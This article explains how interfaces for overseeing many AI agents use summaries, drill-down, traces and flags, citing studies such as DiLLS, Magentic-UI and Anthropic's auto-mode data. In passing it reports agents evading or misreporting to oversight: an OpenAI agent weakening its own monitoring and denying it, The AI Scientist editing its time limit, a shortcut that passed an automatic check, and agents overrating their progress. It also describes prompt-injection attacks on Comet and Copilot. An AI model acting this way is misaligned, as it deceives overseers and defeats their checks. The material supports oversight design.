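# Progressive disclosure in the oversight of AI agents: summaries, drill-down and flagged anomalies

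## Why one person cannot read everything many agents do

Progressive disclosure is an interface design technique in which the screen shows a short account first and reveals more detail when the reader asks for it. Designers of office software were using the term by 1982 for a way of keeping menus and settings manageable. The technique is now also used to oversee AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools over many steps. Organisations now run many agents at once, and each agent leaves a record far longer than the result it delivers. An oversight interface therefore opens with a summary of what all the agents are doing, lets a person open the evidence behind it, and marks actions that look uncertain, borderline or surprising.

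A reviewer is a person who oversees agents through the interface, and a fleet is all the agents that one team of reviewers is responsible for. How well the interface works depends on how much of the fleet's activity a reviewer can take in, which is very little when the fleet has more than a few agents.

### What an agent leaves behind

An agent gets a goal, such as repairing a program or finding a figure on the web, and works out its own steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the instruction to the final result. A run's trace is its stored record, which contains the messages, the model's reasoning text, its tool calls and their results, and any screenshots.

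Magentic-One is a team of five agents that share a task. An Orchestrator plans the work and instructs the others. A Web Surfer operates a browser, a File Surfer opens documents, a Coder writes programs and an Executor runs them. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) shows a short stretch of one trace. The Orchestrator asks the Web Surfer to sort a table on the current web page. The Web Surfer logs a "thought" about which low-level action would do this, which the other agents never receive. It then clicks, and reports which part of the page it clicked on. After these four entries, a reader still has to work out whether the table is in the right order.

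Traces are made of hundreds of small moves. Epperson and colleagues asked a team of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which came to 7,230 words in the raw log, and got the answer wrong. They also got a question about a baseball player's 1977 season wrong, after 71 messages and 6,368 words. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) retell the presidents example and compare the log to a research paper in length. Reading the presidents log at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour.

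Few people would read the full record of the agents' work straight through, but skimming is slow too. In one part of their study, Epperson and colleagues gave six people with a computer science background 15 minutes with each failed run, and told them both the correct answer and the agents' wrong one. Those using the new debugging tool still read for about ten minutes on average before trying their first change. They knew from the start that the run had failed, which a reviewer usually doesn't know.

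Checking only an agent's result, and not its trace, can miss mistakes. Passi and Singh describe a case from a biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted margin and the agent passed the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only by reading how the agent had reached the number. On another batch of flies, the same shortcut might well have given a wrong answer.

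OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a group of agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, with on the order of 10,000 of them working at the same time. They arrived at the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). At ten seconds per message, a person would need 7,500 hours to read the messages alone, which is nearly four years of full-time work.

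Nobody had to read them to know that the proof holds, because a further 17 hours of work translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Most of what agents do has no such checker. Even a perfect check of the result doesn't show what the agents did to reach it, such as which sites they visited or which limits they tried to get around.

### From approving each action to watching

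The obvious way to oversee an agent is to make it ask before it acts. The agent proposes a command, and a person approves or rejects it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026.

As people gain experience with agents, they become less likely to approve each action individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions and found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, on around 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Users who approve every command have little reason to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong.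 Anthropic interprets these trends as a shift from approving actions to monitoring and intervening.

That reading is plausible, but others also fit the data. Claude Code shipped with manual approval switched on, so some of the change may just be people getting round to changing the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching a fault. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news account of the study, adds that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Almost all of this evidence concerns programming, where running the code exposes many mistakes,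 so people may be slower to stop approving each action in law or medicine.

People are also less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who build their own products on Claude, humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. (Claude classified the calls and tended to overestimate human involvement, so both figures are upper bounds.) Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps. The agent partly compensates by stopping on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The agent therefore partly decides when a person should look, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

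Approval prompts also protect less than they seem to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each tester's coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a made-up environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product. Even so, the artificial setting would need to have lowered the refusal rate a great deal for the true rate to be reassuring.

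Since August 14, 2026, the classifier has replaced the prompts by default in new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour. But he noted that 11% of dangerous commands got past the classifier, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have stopped attacks that hide malicious instructions in the content an agent reads.

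Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of single commands but 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but the difference still bears on what an interface should show, because a plan gives a person something to disagree with, which a single shell command often does not.

Laurynas Adomaitis, an AI researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agents open in seven terminal windows. Each window shows one process line by line, but nothing on the screen shows how far each agent has got or how a decision in one window affects the work in another. Terminal windows are already inadequate for overseeing seven agents, so a larger fleet needs a different kind of display.

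### Overview first, details on demand

Interface designers dealt with too much information on a small screen long before AI agents existed. The designers of the Xerox Star, an early office computer, defined progressive disclosure as "hiding complexity until it is needed" in an April 1982 *BYTE* article, which the online archive GUIdebook reproduces. A caption in GUIdebook's *The Xerox Star* (2005) gives an example. Someone setting paragraph spacing sees a few standard choices, and a box for typing an exact number appears only after they pick "Other".

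Most of the evidence that progressive disclosure helps comes from people learning to use software. In his July 2026 essay *Progressive Disclosure*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen cites a 1984 experiment at IBM by John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers, who blocked a word processor's advanced functions for beginners. Those beginners learned more quickly how to type a letter and did better on a later comprehension test. A comparison group with the full program lost almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the blocked version prevented. The experiment is good evidence for hiding functions that beginners don't need, but it doesn't show whether people will find a problem in details one level below what they first see, as a reviewer must.

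The standard rule for viewing large collections of data is "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand", from Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996). He had rediscovered it in ten projects. The viewer starts with the whole collection, zooms in on the part that looks interesting, filters out what doesn't matter, and opens single items last. He wrote that details should be easy to browse once the collection is down to a few dozen items. He also wanted the software to keep a history of viewers' steps so they could retrace them, and complained that most prototypes did not.

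Shneiderman's examples were collections such as films and houses for sale. A house has a price and a location, and a slider can remove every house above a certain price without error. Runs have a few attributes of this kind, such as duration, cost and the tools used. But finding out whether the agent did what its instructions required means reading the trace. In a large fleet, a language model called the summariser reads it and writes down the result. Because the summary is a new piece of text, it can contradict the trace, which could not happen on the Star, where the visible style and the hidden settings belonged to the same object.

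Faults are also rare. Nielsen's first guideline is to sort by frequency of use, with everyday tools on the first screen and the rest in a labelled drawer. Applied mechanically to a fleet of agents, this would fill the first screen with routine successes. Nielsen makes an exception for decisions and dangers, because "A hidden convenience costs a click; a hidden alarm costs an incident." For agents, he would put the outcome on the first level, along with any risky action awaiting approval, such as spending money or deleting files, and keep the full trace one click below. This works for dangers the designer can list in advance, but any other kind of fault stays off the first screen until something flags it.

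Robotics researchers had meanwhile been counting how many robots one person can operate at once, a number that Olsen and Wood called fan-out in *Fan-out* (2004). The usual formula, set out in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), adds neglect time to interaction time and divides the sum by interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long each round of attention takes. A robot that manages nine minutes alone and then needs one minute of attention therefore gives a fan-out of (9 + 1) / 1, or ten. In Olsen and Wood's own trials with simulated robots, the benefit levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which also cites experiments where the design of the interface strongly affected the number. *FleetScape* (2026), on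 drones, suggests that this is partly because many interfaces scatter information over separate camera feeds, instrument panels and maps, so the person in charge loses track of the overall situation. Remote operators of delivery and rescue robots either watch continuously or respond to alerts, as *Attune* (2026) describes, and people overseeing fleets of agents have the same choice. The formula fits agents less well, because it assumes that neglect shows up as a drop in performance, whereas an agent that has made a mistake can carry on and deliver a tidy result, as the fruit fly case showed.

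### The layers of an oversight interface

An interface built on these ideas has five layers. The lowest is the record, which consists of the traces themselves. The second is the run summary, the summariser's short account of a single run. The third is the fleet overview, which covers many runs together. The summariser often produces it by summarising its own summaries in stages. The fourth is the flags, which mark runs or actions for a reviewer, often because they are anomalies. An anomaly is only a departure from the expected course and may be harmless. The fifth is review, in which the reviewer moves from the summary to the more detailed record behind it (the drill-down) and decides what to do.

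Information missing from one level is also missing from the levels above it. If the software never recorded an action, no summary can include it, and if the summariser leaves a fault out of a run summary, the overview built on that summary will lack it too. A reviewer will probably never see a run that wasn't flagged. Even when reviewers do see a run, they may miss a fault in it, because people tend to accept a wrong result when the account of it looks right, a habit researchers call overreliance.

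Passi and Singh warn against responding to this problem by showing reviewers more. They argue that builders tend to display whatever the system makes easily available, such as a scrolling log of tool calls, when reviewers need the few cues that reveal a failure in time to act on it. Time matters most when the reviewer is monitoring a live run. In a later audit the reviewer can read at leisure, but harm such as the loss of a file may already have been done.

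### A fleet of 10,000 runs a day

A hypothetical fleet of agents shows what these layers have to achieve. The agents complete 10,000 runs a day, and 20 of those contain a consequential fault, such as a deleted customer record or a wrong figure that somebody goes on to use. The fleet has two reviewers, who each have five hours a day for review and need six minutes per run, so together they can review 100 runs a day. Reviewing every run would take 1,000 hours a day, or 200 reviewers.

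Six minutes per run is an optimistic estimate. A reviewer would have to read 1,200 words a minute to finish a trace as long as the one about presidents' birthplaces in that time, so the estimate depends on the reviewer having a decent summary and reading only selected parts of the trace. At half an hour per run, the fleet would need 1,000 reviewers.

If the two reviewers picked their 100 runs at random, they would see 1% of the day's work and, on average, 1% of the faults, or one faulty run every five days. Another 99 faulty runs would go unread in that time. Flagging has to find more faults than random selection does, and four measures describe how well it does this. The right-hand column of the table is based on a day when the system flags 100 runs and 10 of them turn out to be faulty.

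| Measure | Meaning | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all runs that contain a consequential fault | 20 of 10,000, or 0.2% |
| Recall | Share of faulty runs that get flagged | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of sound runs that get flagged | 90 of 9,980, or 0.9% |
| Precision | Share of flagged runs that are in fact faulty | 10 of 100, or 10% |

This is fifty times better than picking runs at random, but the reviewers would still spend nine-tenths of their day on runs with nothing wrong. Faults are so rare that even a false-alarm rate below 1% produces more false alarms than there are faulty runs. The reviewers can calculate precision from the runs they open, but not recall or the base rate, because both depend on faults in runs that nobody opened.

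## Recording what agents did so it can be checked

A reviewer who opens a flagged run can let it continue, stop it, undo what it did, report it, or change what the agent may do in future. Each choice depends on different facts, and the software has to save most of them while the agent is working, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

### What each decision needs from the record

Letting a run continue requires the least. The reviewer compares the instruction with what the agent has done so far.

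The reviewer needs to get the record quickly to stop a run in time. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. A trace that reached reviewers the next morning would have been too late to stop it. The reviewer also has to see unfinished work, because if an agent is stopped after it takes money from one account but before it pays the money into another, both accounts will be wrong.

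Undoing an action requires a record of the earlier state. If an agent overwrites a customer's address, a log entry that reads "address updated" isn't enough to restore the old one. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In the case of an email, the reviewer at least needs to know who received it.

A report needs exact times, software versions and the original text the agent read, because it has to convince people who weren't watching. To change an agent's permissions, a reviewer must know which permissions it had, who granted them and which ones it used.

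Suppose a customer service agent has to refund a €40 order and refunds €400 instead. A usable trace of that run would contain the following.

| Part of the trace | In the refund run |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Refund order 5512", with the name of the employee who gave it |
| Permissions | Refunds of up to €500, and who set that limit |
| Tool calls with arguments | The refund tool, with the amount 400 |
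| Tool results | The order page the agent read, and the payment service's reply |
| Changes to files and accounts | The customer's balance before and after |
| Parent and child agents | A second agent that looked up the order and passed on the amount |
| Times | The start and end of each call |
| Versions | The model, the prompt and the agent software |

The arguments matter because the tool's name would show only that the agent issued a refund, which was its task. The results matter because agents act on what they read. Srikumar and Nguyen describe an attack in which text hidden on a web page sent Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract the login details. A list of tool calls would show the visit to the banking site, but only the saved text of the earlier page would show where the instruction came from.

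The trace also needs to include the limits the agent was working under. Passi and Singh describe Sakana AI's test of The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw the edit without knowing about the limit could mistake it for ordinary programming. In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose that a person set an agent's scope and constraints before it starts, and that the software then keep a journal of its activity.

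If a change to the prompt caused the €400 refund, every run since that change may have the same fault. The reviewer can use the recorded version number to find those runs, including ones that nobody has opened.

### From a number on the overview to one tool call

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry, the records that programs automatically send about their own activity. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation with a start and an end. Each span has an identifier and also carries the identifier of the span that started it, called its parent. All the spans of one run also share an identifier, so software can assemble them into a tree.

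OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set common names for what agents do, such as "invoke_agent" for starting an agent and "execute_tool" for using a tool. A simplified record of the refund run would look like this.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | invoke_agent | Refund agent, version 2.3 |
| B | A | invoke_agent | Order-lookup agent, version 1.1 |
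| C | B | execute_tool | Read the page for order 5512 |
| D | A | execute_tool | Issue a refund of €400 |

Suppose the overview shows that the fleet refunded €61,300 today, a total the software calculated by adding up the amounts in all the refund spans. A reviewer who clicks on it sees those spans listed by size and opens D, which is unusually large. The reviewer goes up to D's parent, the refund agent A, then down to B and C, and finds that the lookup agent misread the order page. No language model wrote any part of this chain, so the total can't contradict the spans beneath it.

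Counting works less well for faults. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells developers to pass the error status of a failed tool call up to the parent span, so that the failure shows higher in the tree. But the €400 refund produced no error, because the payment service carried out a valid request. An agent that hits a timeout, tries again and succeeds may still have an error in its tree. An error count on the overview therefore measures how often operations failed, which is a poor guide to how often agents did the wrong thing.

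A fleet can also follow the standard and still lack most of the evidence. OpenTelemetry requires every agent span to record only the type of operation and the model provider. Spans should also include the agent's name, identifier and version when these are available. The message history, which includes the arguments and results of tool calls, is recorded only if a developer enables it, so the refund span might not contain the amount.

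Permissions are missing for a different reason. TinyFish points out that the identity fields show a developer which software ran, while an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. The fleet's owner has to add that information. The standard is also still in development, according to TrueFoundry, another vendor, which advises teams to track which version they use. If a new version renames a field and nobody updates the query behind the overview, a count can fall to zero even though the agents are behaving as before.

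### The agent's account, the tool log and the outside system

A reviewer can learn what happened from the agent's written account of its work, from the tool log, or from the outside system itself, such as the bank account, folder or shopping cart. The tool log is a separate record, made by software, of the calls sent and the replies received. These three sources usually agree, but an interface that shows only one of them gives the reviewer no way to notice when they don't.

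*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's log did not match the browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

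The participant could have found evidence of the mistake in Magentic-UI's live browser view, which sits next to the log, or in the screenshots taken at intervals. But the log was easier to read and answered the participant's question directly. The log also mixes text descriptions of the agent's actions with summaries of groups of actions, so a line in it can look like a machine's record of an event when it is closer to the agent's account of one.

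A strict tool log might not have settled the matter either. It could show that the agent clicked "Add" three times, but a shop can ignore a click if, say, the customer hasn't chosen a size. Confirming what was added would still require checking the cart. This was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the task, which are too few to estimate how often such errors happen. It does show that a person can have the correct information on the screen and still rely on the wrong line of text.

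The obvious remedy is to check the outside system after any action that matters. Separate software should do this, with permission to read but not to change anything. It can read the cart again, fetch the new account balance or list the files in a folder, and then store the result beside the agent's report so the interface can mark any difference.

Such checks can mislead if someone else changes the account after the agent acts, and some systems can't be inspected. Screenshots can miss the relevant moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to retake some by hand for a later part of their study because the agent had captured pages before they loaded or hadn't scrolled to the text it cited. The state of the outside system also doesn't show how it came about. In the fruit fly case, the final number was acceptable, and only the record of the agent's steps showed that the method was wrong.

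### Why an agent's own account is not proof

An agent that has wrongly concluded that it added three items to a cart will report three items, because the same model writes the report from the same information it had when it made the mistake. Asking the agent to confirm what it did is therefore a weak check unless the question makes it look at the cart again.

An agent's report can also be false when the agent had the facts. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. If an agent can edit the program that writes its log, it can make the log as unreliable as its own report. The recorder should therefore run somewhere the agent can't change, such as the server that receives its tool calls.

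Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text goes into the trace. It is tempting evidence because it seems to explain things that can't be learned from a tool log. Passi and Singh's examples include why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint, or changed strategy halfway through. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for monitoring this reasoning for signs of unsafe plans before the agent acts on them.

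That works only if the reasoning reflects what drives the action. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out part of the cause. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and a model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without working anything out in writing. An agent planning twenty steps ahead may have more need to write its plan down. Even so, the result shows that written reasoning can't be assumed to be a complete account.

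Explanations that a model writes afterwards, when someone asks why it acted, are weaker still because they played no part in the action. Passi and Singh, drawing on earlier research, conclude that such explanations are often inaccurate, incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways hard to detect. They call these explanations a poor and possibly harmful substitute for a reliable audit.

A reviewer can still use an agent's written reasoning. If the agent writes that it plans to get around a limit, the reviewer has a good reason to open the run, but not finding such a statement is much weaker evidence that the agent had no such plan.

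### What recording costs

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging everything would be impractically expensive. In their example, a bank whose agents check new clients would have to store and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They give no figure, and storage looks affordable for the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 runs a day.

The presidents run from the previous section had 90 messages and 7,230 words. Every time an agent calls a model, it sends the conversation so far, and a simple logger saves the whole conversation again. With one call per message, the log would contain 1 + 2 + … + 90 = 4,095 messages, about 45 times the original. Ten thousand such runs a day would produce only about 20 gigabytes of text. Screenshots, at 90 per run and half a megabyte each, would add 450 gigabytes a day, or roughly 80 terabytes over six months. A company could store that without much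 trouble. Processing it is more likely to be expensive, particularly if language models have to read it all.

Recording less saves money. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where tools often log only one data packet in a thousand. That works for measuring traffic but would work badly for finding rare faults. If the hypothetical fleet recorded one run in a thousand, it would keep ten runs a day and capture a faulty one about every 50 days. A random choice made at the start of a run also can't depend on how the run turns out.

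Srikumar and Nguyen's main proposal is better. They would record high-stakes work in detail and routine work lightly, so that an agent doing compliance checks on loans gets more attention than one summarising meeting notes. But it is hard to know in advance which work is high-stakes. Their article describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker email the assistant instructions to leak a user's sensitive files, without the user clicking on anything. An assistant that summarises meetings may have access to the same files. An agent's access is therefore a better basis than its assigned task for deciding how much to record.

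Traces also create a privacy problem, which is harder to solve with money. An agent that works in someone's accounts copies whatever it reads into the trace, including other people's messages and medical or financial details. OpenTelemetry warns that the message fields are likely to contain personal data, and lets developers filter or shorten them. But shortening can remove evidence. If the hidden instruction to the Comet agent came near the end of a long web page, for example, it would be cut from the trace.

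Someone also has to decide who may read the traces. A reviewer checking one refund may not need the customer's whole correspondence. Drill-down can limit what reviewers see if the interface records who opened what and hides personal content until a reviewer has a reason to open it. This protects the customer less than it seems to if the summary already contains the sensitive details.

The records are also often in several places. Within a single system, Passi and Singh found them spread over plans, action traces, tool calls, memory and the context given to the model. Srikumar and Nguyen add that in the bank's case, different organisations hold the data and don't share it. The parent links between spans then stop at the company's boundary, so a reviewer can see that the agent asked an outside service for a credit history but not how the service produced it. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared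 trace format that covers which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with rules on access and retention built in from the start.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and monitor it, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must be able to interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the article's term for overreliance.

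Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, set two new starting dates. The article will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agent that repairs a company's software would usually not count as high-risk.

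The record-keeping rules take effect on the same dates. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise (both articles are reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Six months may be too short for a fault that surfaces late, such as a wrong figure in a company's annual accounts.

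An inspector can check fairly easily whether logs exist and how old they are. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is harder to check whether oversight is effective, because the usual standards and checklists don't capture it. Magentic-UI would have done well on a checklist of oversight features, since it had a log, screenshots and a live view of the browser, but the participant still believed there were three items in the cart.

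## Summarising one run at several levels of detail

An oversight interface can show each run at several levels of detail, from a summary of a sentence or two to the full trace. The designer has to decide how to divide the trace into parts to summarise, and that choice affects which faults a reviewer can notice without opening the trace.

### A run of 12 steps

Suppose a company tells an agent to email a reminder to every customer with an invoice more than 30 days overdue, then save a list of those invoices with the total owed. Each customer has one invoice. The agent takes 12 steps.

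| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote a plan: find the invoices, send the reminders, save the list | Nothing |
| 2 | Searched the billing system for invoices over 30 days late | A page of results |
| 3 | Read the page | 50 invoices, with "1–50 of 68" at the bottom |
| 4 | Copied the invoices into a list | A list of 50 |
| 5 | Looked up the customers' email addresses | 50 addresses |
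| 6 | Opened the reminder template | The text of the reminder |
| 7 | Sent 50 reminders | The mail server accepted 47 and refused 3 |
| 8 | Searched old messages for the 3 customers' other addresses | No results |
| 9 | Sent the 3 reminders again | The mail server refused all 3 |
| 10 | Added up the amounts | €41,200 |
| 11 | Saved the spreadsheet | A confirmation |
| 12 | Compared the spreadsheet with its own list | 50 rows in both |

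In this run, three customers got no reminder because their addresses didn't work. The agent also never opened the second page of results, so another 18 customers got no reminder and the total is too low.

### Ways to divide a trace

The simplest way to divide a run is by time. Software can place every step on a timeline without a language model, and a reviewer can see at once that an agent has spent an hour on one web page. But a step's length is a poor guide to its importance. The agent probably read the results page in a few seconds, so the step where it went wrong would be one of the smallest marks on the timeline.

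Fixed rules can group the steps of a run into meaningful phases. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) divides programming runs into orientation, implementation, validation, debugging and finalisation. Everything before the agent first writes to a file is orientation, running tests is validation, and edits after a failed test are debugging. The same trace always gives the same phases. However, the rules can't separate good work from bad, so they would also label it debugging if an agent weakened a failing test to make it pass.

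Dividing the invoice run by the agent's plan gives three parts: finding the invoices, sending the reminders and saving the list. This makes a skipped part easy to see, but agents often depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans with tool logs in 2,646 programming sessions and found that agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. Many agents also had more than one plan. They wrote a task list early on, then described their next few steps in prose after reading the code. The two kinds of plan overlapped only weakly, so an interface that divides a run by plan will divide it differently depending on which plan it uses.

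Dividing a run by subtask follows the work the agent did. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, an interface for coding agents that shows each subtask as a card. The card contains a diagram in which each action is a circle, larger if the action was slower and red if it failed. Clicking on an action opens its place in the log. In interviews before VibeTrace was built, 12 experienced users doubted summaries written by agents because these often described actions without evidence, so VibeTrace draws its diagrams from recorded actions. Subtasks are easiest to separate when one agent hands work to another. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for building agents in which every nested system keeps its own record, so the boundary is already in the data. When a single agent works through invoices, there is no such boundary, and a person or a model has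 to choose one.

Research agents make many choices that don't appear in the final result. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a run as a tree of decisions with the research goal at the root. It marks each direction as pursued, deferred or ruled out, and gives the agent's reason. The runs in the study had on average 22 deferred and 6 ruled-out options. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window beside a document viewer. The chat log contained the same kinds of abandoned options, but participants often failed to find them. Their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 3.8 with the log and 6.0 with Atlas. These are self-ratings, so they don't show how well participants understood the run. The tree can also include only choices the agent noticed. The invoice agent never considered the second page, so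 its tree would have no branch for it.

The last option is to start from the instruction and list what it requires. For the invoice run, one requirement is that every customer with an overdue invoice gets a reminder. To check that, a reviewer needs to know how many such customers there were, which is shown at the bottom of the page in step 3. None of the other divisions leads there so directly. But a list of requirements leaves out any harm that the instruction didn't mention. If the agent had also deleted some old invoices, every requirement could still be marked as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues have also tested this design with people, and warn that a summary of the general process can hide errors in how the agent carried it out.

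An interface can combine more than one of these. A plan and a list of requirements miss different faults, so it makes sense to show the requirements first and organise the evidence below them by plan step or subtask.

### How DiLLS builds its three levels

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most fully developed systems for dividing a run by plan. It helps developers find out why a team of agents failed, and is designed for teams led by a central agent, such as the Orchestrator in Magentic-One.

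The three levels come from Activity Theory, a psychological account of human behaviour that separates an activity from the actions and operations that make it up. In Sheng and colleagues' example, the activity is a volunteer event that helps a local community, coordinating the volunteers is an action, and sending an email is an operation. An "action" in DiLLS is therefore a whole step of the plan, such as reading a document, which may take many tool calls.

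**Activity.** The top level is a table of the plans the agents tried. Each row is one action, with its status (completed, failed or not started), the agents that worked on it, and their progress. If the agents gave up on a plan and wrote another, a warning icon appears between the two. Hovering over it shows the agents' explanation of what went wrong and what they intended to change.

**Action.** The middle level lists the operations within one action. The list shows a short version of each instruction the Orchestrator gave. For the other agents, it shows the type of each operation, such as opening a web address or reading a page, and summarises the result.

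**Operation.** The bottom level is the log, which DiLLS formats so that it is easier to read.

Much of this information isn't in an ordinary log, so DiLLS prompts the agents to assess their own work and report on their progress, including how they formed or revised a plan and what state each action is in. Sheng and colleagues adapted the prompts from Magentic-One, where the Orchestrator already checks whether the task is complete and whether the team is stuck in a loop. A language model then adds short descriptions of the operations.

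The answers also determine how the table looks. DiLLS marks each operation as making progress or not, and joins neighbouring operations with the same mark into a segment with its own summary. When a developer clicks on a segment, such as a long one without progress, the middle level highlights its operations and fades the rest. Clicking on one of these operations opens its log entry, and a return icon leads back to its row in the table, which an animation points out. Ten of the 12 developers who tested DiLLS said they valued being able to move between levels this way.

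Because the marks come from the agents, they can be wrong, like any self-assessment. One developer in the study noticed that a new plan had got no further than the old one. The agents had again found the web address of an article and again failed to extract the information they needed, but they counted this as progress. The developer opened the details and concluded that the agents weren't taking the results of the earlier plan into account. The wrong mark was useful in this case because the evidence contradicting it was next to it, but a reviewer who looked only at the table would have seen progress.

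### What the DiLLS experiment measured

Sheng and colleagues ran 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, through Magentic-One and chose four that it got wrong. One asked how many more questions in a table from a 2001 article were about dogs than about owners. Twelve developers then diagnosed two failed runs each, one with DiLLS and one with a chronological log, with 20 minutes for each run. Three developers examined each run with DiLLS and three with the log.

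| Measure | Plain log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person, on average | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of reported failures that all three people found | 20% | 58% |
| Share that only one person found | 50% | 17% |

The rises in reported failures and in confidence were both statistically significant. The gain was clearest for failures that span a whole run, such as impractical plans and skipped actions. People using the log had to scroll back and forth between a plan and the operations meant to carry it out.

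However, the study had no list of the real failures in each run. Sheng and colleagues explain that diagnosis depends on a developer's experience and opinions, which makes a correct answer hard to establish. They asked participants to cite evidence for each failure and say how they would repair it. That probably discouraged wild guesses, but a participant could still cite a real log entry and misinterpret it.

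The result therefore shows that developers reported more failures with DiLLS, but not how many of those failures were real. If some reports were mistaken, the rise in confidence would be a drawback. The better agreement between participants doesn't show that the failures were real either, because all three people looking at a case in DiLLS saw the same status marks, and a wrong mark could lead them all to the same wrong diagnosis.

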